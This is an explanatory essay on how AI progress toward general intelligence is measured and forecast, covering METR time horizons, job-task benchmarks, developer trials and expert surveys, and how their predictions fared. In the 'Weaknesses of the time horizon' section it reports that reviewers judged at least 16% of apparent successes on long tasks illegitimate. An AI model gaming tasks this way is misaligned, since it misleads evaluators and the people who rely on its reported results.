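Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^k must equal 1/4, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

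*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, estimated that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, puts the original GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra of METR. Cotra had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that already seemed much too low.

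Horizons at 80% are much shorter. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

That is about 11,000 times Ng's one second. But Ng meant mental tasks that an ordinary person can do, while METR's tasks are mostly programming problems for specialists. A model can therefore have a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks and still miscount mugs in a photograph that a person could count in a few seconds.

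### How 50% relates to 80%

Few employers would hand over work that fails half the time, so it helps to know how quickly a horizon shrinks when the required success rate goes up. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. Suppose its 50% horizon is eight hours. Half of its attempts survive the first eight hours, half of those survive the next eight, and the success rate on a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/8). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

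t = 8 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) = 8 × 0.322 ≈ 2.6 hours

For 99% success, the same model gives about seven minutes.

METR's measurements fall faster than that. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but no model METR had measured by April 2026 had an 80% horizon above 1.5 hours. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was therefore at least eight times its 80% horizon, which corresponds to a k of 2/3 or less in METR's formula.

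Models probably stay below 80% success until tasks become very short because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If some fairly short tasks also contain something a model can't do, those failures keep its success rate below 80%. Users who can work out which tasks fall in the reliable third can depend on the model for those tasks much more than its 50% horizon suggests.

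### Weaknesses of the time horizon

METR has too few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. As a result, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is another problem on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

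The choice of tasks also affects the result. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes between the two versions of METR's test, although the model had not changed.

Errors in the human times affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons. METR counts only the people who finished a task and treats their average time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, including failed attempts and allowing for uncertainty in the times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

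The growth rate depends on the starting date. METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 on, every 131 days from 2023 on and every 89 days from 2024 on. If these rates continued for a year, horizons would grow about 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold, respectively.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from the data. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier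 years.

The largest limitation is the narrow range of subjects tested. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their answers can be scored by software. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but Epoch AI warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred in work that is harder to check.

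METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is an update on skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design a new evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models' judgement is improving, but ratings like these are hard to turn into a doubling time.

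### Scoring a list of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to people's test scores. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, so a system at the level of the educated adult would score 100.

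| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

No person has a set of scores like GPT-5's, so its total of 57 does not mean it has a little over half of a person's abilities. Someone with full marks in mathematics who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job. Adding up the points lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of another, but most jobs need several abilities at once. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores, by contrast, is zero, because one of them is zero. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati (2025) proposed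 a compromise that averages over a range of rules, some of which penalize weak areas more severely than others. GPT-5 scored 24% on this measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight abilities equally because they wanted to reward breadth. That is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence, but jobs rely on some abilities more than others. An accountant, for example, needs working memory far more than hearing.

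A list of abilities drawn from tests of people may also miss some of the things machines lack. Factor analysis, the method behind such lists, finds abilities on which people differ. If nearly everyone has an ability to about the same degree, such as knowing that a cup will fall when pushed off a table, it will hardly show up in the differences between their scores.

The scores date from October 2025. Today's models would presumably do much better on vision and on-the-spot reasoning, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Google's image questions and ARC-AGI-3. There is less reason to expect full marks for storing memories as long as models' weights stay fixed during use.

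The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not add anything up. For Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the goal was to identify what stood between the systems of September 2025 and AI that could automate most mental work. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and held a workshop, and arrived at eight indicators of progress. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises the findings under six headings, with examples of evidence to look for:

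- **Tasks that are hard to verify.** A model might win an essay prize with human judges.
- **Tasks that take people a long time.** METR's horizons are the main evidence, along with signs that a model is keeping itself on track.
- **Complex environments.** Anthropic once put Claude in charge of a vending machine, and it failed to make a profit.
- **Reliability.** Benchmarks can measure how often models make things up.
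- **Adaptability.** Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning.
- **Original insight.** Journals might accept papers written by AI, or more of its hypotheses might turn out to be right.

A profile like this is less convenient than a single number, but it shows where progress has occurred. In 2025, most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. A year later, AI had determined the exponent of matrix multiplication, though we can infer little from that about the first item on the list. AISI mostly interviewed people who think bigger language models may be enough for AGI, and experts who think AGI requires a completely different approach might have named other barriers.

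### Judging finished work

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do a job is to give it tasks from that job. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *GDPval*, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks, which include producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan, take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

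In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. In a win rate, a loss for slightly uglier slides also counts the same as a loss for a care plan that would have harmed the patient.

The *Remote Labor Index* by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, appeared within weeks of *GDPval* and produced a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, animated videos, small games and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work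 as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted or empty files, left out parts of the job, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The agents dated from autumn 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, applies a similar standard to software. It measures whether the people who maintain a project would accept an AI-written change into their code. A change that works can still fail, for example because it duplicates existing code or would be hard to maintain. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison of models.

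Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its combined scale of benchmark results. The test covers only one small research group, but the people who needed the work judged it themselves.

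### Trials with developers

People still work alongside most AI used in the workplace, so METR also tested whether AI makes them faster. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

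Random assignment is the strength of this design, because people might otherwise use AI mainly on the easy tasks. The error in the programmers' own estimates matters as much as the slowdown, since it suggests that surveys of how much time people think AI saves them may be badly wrong.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. The design had also become less reliable, because between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger.

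METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. In a pilot, all participants used AI on the same task, speeding up a program that trains models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had a reason to hold back tasks. However, because the pilot only compares two models, it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

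### Why the results disagree

In autumn 2025, the best models matched or beat professionals almost half the time on *GDPval*, but agents completed only 2.5% of projects on the *Remote Labor Index*. The length of the work could explain part of this gap. If an agent succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks and its chance of failing each hour stays constant, it would succeed on 0.476^(29/7), or about 5%, of projects that take 29 hours, the average length on the *Remote Labor Index*. But a few very long projects raise that average. The median project took about 11.5 hours, for which the same calculation gives 30%.

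Task selection probably matters more. *GDPval* consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects involve a lot of design, animation and 3D modelling, which require a model to check its output visually. Neither set is a random sample of work in the economy, so neither percentage measures the share of work that AI can do.

Results also depend on whether software or a person judges the work. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the projects in its first developer trial. The model's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests in 38% of cases, but a human reviewer found none of it ready to merge because it lacked documentation or adequate tests, or was badly formatted.

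METR designs its tasks to require no unwritten context, so an outsider can do them from the instructions alone. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project works much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

This may account for much of the gap that the writer Ramez Naam found between benchmarks and company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the estimates at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also puts a frontier estimate of 26.7 hours at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that the company's internal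 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

The estimates in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from other benchmarks, not METR measurements. Even so, 12 minutes is far below the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos. But if OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, the two figures use different units. Dividing 3 hours 6 minutes by 5 to 18 gives 10 to 37 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. The calculation is rough and rests on one small experiment, and Mythos isn't an OpenAI model, but it suggests that the benchmark and the company data conflict less than they seem to. Naam also lists the objection that some real assignments are impossible. If no one can do more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length, no model can reach 80% at that length.

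Uneven reliability widens the gap further, because real jobs combine many kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI that show how much success can vary within one company. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take between two and four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An agent's average score on these last two kinds of work would be 52%, but if a project needs one task of each, and success at one doesn't affect the other, the agent would finish both only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

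### Missing capability or slow adoption?

A model that could do a job perfectly would still change nothing until people used it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last step is the slowest, which is why electric power took so long to replace steam in factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

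Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, hospitals across the United States adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so little that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

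The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. Adoption has been fast where workers are keen and the work is already done on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Many programmers in METR's second trial no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, even for pay. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

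However, AI companies are the easiest places for AI to spread, because they employ people who understand the tools and a bug in an experiment rarely hurts anyone. Their experience is evidence against the idea that adoption must take decades everywhere, but it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI. Heavy use also doesn't prove that a tool is useful. The programmers in METR's first trial used AI freely while it slowed them down.

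Tests of finished work help to separate slow adoption from limits in the models, because researchers give the job to the model whether or not a real employer would. If an agent delivers an empty file to a client, slow adoption isn't the cause. Results are harder to interpret when models match experts on most *GDPval* tasks but companies hardly change how they work. Managers may be slow to adopt the models, or the tasks may leave out the parts of the job that models can't do.

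An employer could find out whether a model lacks the capability to do a job by giving it the same files, messages and access to colleagues that a new employee gets, and comparing their work after a few months. Epoch AI's experiment comes closest to this. Epoch AI is an AI research organisation and had good reason to use a model that met its standard, so its results point to missing capability, at least for the work it tried.

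## What have AI researchers believed about the gap, and how accurate were they?

Tests like Epoch AI's measure what models can do now, but not how long it will take to close the remaining gap. For that, people have mostly turned to AI researchers, who have been making forecasts with specific dates since the 1950s.

The first forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, and the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture 38 years later. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation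 the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

All four had reason to be impressed, because programs were already proving theorems in logic. But they committed the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that early success on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. Half a century later, many researchers were far too pessimistic instead.

### Centuries to go

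In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson (2012) tried to avoid relying on forecasts by asking about past progress. Hanson, the economist who had criticised Moravec's argument from computing power, had done AI research until 1993. At conferences and other events, he asked people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He wanted them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

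The table gives some of the answers. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, it needs another 20/p − 20 years.

| Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
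| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median at 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. Mitchell's 2012 answer of 5% gives the same figure (400 − 20 − 8 = 372).

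Hanson questioned only about 15 people he happened to meet, usually one or two from each subfield. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) also lists nine of their answers about the pace of progress: four that it was speeding up, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing down. All three "steady" answers date from 2012, and all four "speeding up" answers from 2014 or later, when deep learning had begun to transform the field.

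If progress accelerates so that the fraction covered doubles every five years, a field at 5% needs only 4.3 more doublings to reach 100%, which would take about 22 years instead of the 380 needed at a steady rate. Even steady progress may have depended on rapidly growing resources. If the computing power available to researchers rose about a thousandfold in those twenty years, another 372 years of the same growth would multiply it by roughly 10⁵⁶, and nobody has a good reason to think that human-level AI needs that much.

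AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the median answer implied only 36 years from 2020. The result depended heavily on experience. Answers from the 69 people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. Veterans had worked through more of the slow period, so the average rate of progress over their careers was lower. In 2023 the same method gave 19 years.

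Hanson's survey was more accurate as a ranking of fields than as a forecast of how long they would take. Cardie's figure for language was the highest for any field that had not already reached human level, and language did advance quickly, though within ten years rather than the forecast eighty. Dollar's figure for robotic manipulation was one of the lowest, and robots still have trouble handling household objects.

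### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked researchers directly when machines would match people. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them took part in the last survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two versions of the question. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. Both told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

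| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

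The questions differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

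Other wording changes also moved the dates. Half of the participants named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

Most researchers evidently work out a date only when asked, and the wording of the question affects which considerations they think of. The 2047 figure is therefore much less reliable than the size of the survey suggests, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the effects of wording.

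Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined researchers' answers about tasks with those about occupations and used medians instead of means. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the result for tasks, which gave an earlier date, far more widely than the result for occupations.

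Another survey took place in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the survey's results should be out soon. The following April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still relied on the 2023 figures.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This prediction is hard to score because it has no deadline and "current approaches" is vague. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and tools, so if a larger version of today's systems became AGI, some of the 76% could say that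 those additions made it a new approach.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that could be checked later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists, who answer questions every month. The project also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

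In August and September 2025, 277 experts on LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

The experts with high forecasts pointed to the gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to computers' ability to check proofs. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

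Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and many doubted that language models could produce the new concepts they thought a solution would need. One expert agreed that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians".

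The same survey asked experts to predict how many of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, regard various weaknesses of AI as serious. The median predictions were:

| Weakness | Share of the panel |
|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% |
| Generalisation | 50% |
| Embodiment (acting in the physical world) | 50% |
| Making things up | 35% |
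| Reasoning | 30% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The experts expected AI to have less trouble with reasoning than with knowing its limits or coping with new situations. Bengio's 2019 slide had listed reasoning among the abilities AI still lacked. It is too early to judge these predictions, but AI reasoning has since advanced very quickly in mathematics, and models still often give wrong answers without signaling doubt.

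In its eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

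Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so it would be wrong to summarize the forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

The panel also repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

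### The dispute over the scenario question

One of the panel's questions drew heavy criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a discussion forum post, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that could handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. The question had no option for little or no progress, so its wording may have encouraged people to expect a lot of progress.

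A co-author of the LEAP report replied that "best match" also covers slower progress than the slow scenario. Some panel members had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both sides had a point, but uneven progress also makes the question hard to answer. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely find new solutions to hard problems, but in mathematics they had passed that point by autumn 2026. Household robots had not clearly reached even the level described in the slow scenario.

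The post also pointed out that the institute had wrongly reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. These are different quantities, just as a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

### How the forecasts turned out

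Several forecasts are now old enough to compare with events:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals (2023 survey) | 2045 | 2026 |
| Long-unsolved problems such as a Millennium problem (2023 survey) | 2050 | 2026 |
| Electrical wiring of a new house (2023 survey) | 2040 | Not yet |
| 33% on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (LEAP, late 2025) | 2030 | Soon after the survey closed |
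| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours (LEAP, spring 2026) | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The 2023 survey's forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. Researchers expected a robot electrician ten years before a machine that could solve a problem like Navier–Stokes, but the mathematics came first. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading company could achieve it within a year of deciding to try. By that definition, solving such problems became feasible by about September 2025, two years after the survey.

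The surprise extended beyond a few famous problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Experts had predicted a programming score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost at once. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. The institute had also found experts and superforecasters too cautious on three older benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics.

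Other abilities took longer than expected. In 2016 researchers thought a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but by late 2026 home robots still relied heavily on human operators. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three AI Impacts surveys, 15 were given later expected dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 one. The expected dates for automating the work of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons also became later. Researchers in the 1960s were too optimistic about nearly everything, while recent forecasters have tended to be too pessimistic about computer work and too optimistic about robots.

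Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions for that year from 421 people in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median prediction was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the respondents expected machines to reach human level by 2030, far earlier than most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Their accuracy over one year is mild evidence for this earlier date, but people can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about longer-term progress.

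### Did the Millennium Prize forecast fail?

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the median expert gave such an event a 10% chance of happening by 2027. Even so, the forecast question will almost certainly be officially resolved as "no" for 2027.

The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule almost ruled out 2027, because a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. He gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Even 2030 is uncertain, because the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was not officially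 recognized for more than seven years. A similar delay would postpone recognition of a new solution until at least 2033.

Mayland will therefore score well for 2027, but for reading the rules rather than foreseeing what AI would do. An expert who was sure that AI would solve a problem in 2026 but overlooked the two-year wait will score badly. The date the solution appeared is a better test of how well experts understood AI, though even that can't fully separate doubts about AI from attention to the rules.

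One surprise doesn't refute a 10% forecast, because one in ten events forecast at 10% should happen. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If one of ten such events happens, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

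The solution favours the higher forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 20% or more for 2027, and another quarter gave 3% or less, so the first group thought the event at least six times as likely as the second did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, two months later also seems to count against the lower forecasts, but less than an independent event would, because the same rapid improvement in models made both results possible.

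Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) set a stricter standard. It required the AI system to be "operating independently" and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. People steered the work on Navier–Stokes, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether that solution meets the standard.

### Did expertise help?

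Expertise seems to have helped a little. Murphy and colleagues found that experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, and experts' forecasts on benchmarks were more accurate. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so technical knowledge of AI seems to have made little difference. Superforecasters' answers were also close to the experts', as were the public's on the Millennium question.

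Long experience may have made forecasts worse. In the 2016 survey, the researchers with twenty years in their subfield gave answers that implied the longest wait. But there were only eight of them, and nobody yet knows how long the wait will be.

The panel discussed two public statements about AI and the Millennium problems. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Hassabis's estimate of a year to eighteen months ran out in July 2026, two months before the Navier–Stokes solution. He was much closer than the president, though he was partly lucky, because a different company solved the problem with different methods.

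### Why experts get it wrong

People who work in a field know its difficulties in detail and tend to assume that a machine will have to overcome each of them, although neural networks learned to translate without a theory of syntax. In the 2023 survey, when AI researchers named an occupation that machines would take over last, more of them chose one in computing and mathematics than in any other category. They may have thought their own kind of work was the hardest to automate because they knew its difficulties best.

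Forecasters also extrapolate from the methods they know. Simon and Minsky had seen programs prove theorems and overestimated the methods behind them, expecting them to work for everything else. In 2025 the cautious members of LEAP had seen language models apply known techniques to fairly easy problems. They expected this limit to last and underestimated how quickly people would improve the models. Both mistakes were understandable, because a method's limits are hard to see until somebody develops it further.

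Recent events also strongly influence forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how many experts moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again within months. In October 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were transforming his profession. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence, but if a few months of news can move it by years, survey results partly reflect events just before the survey.

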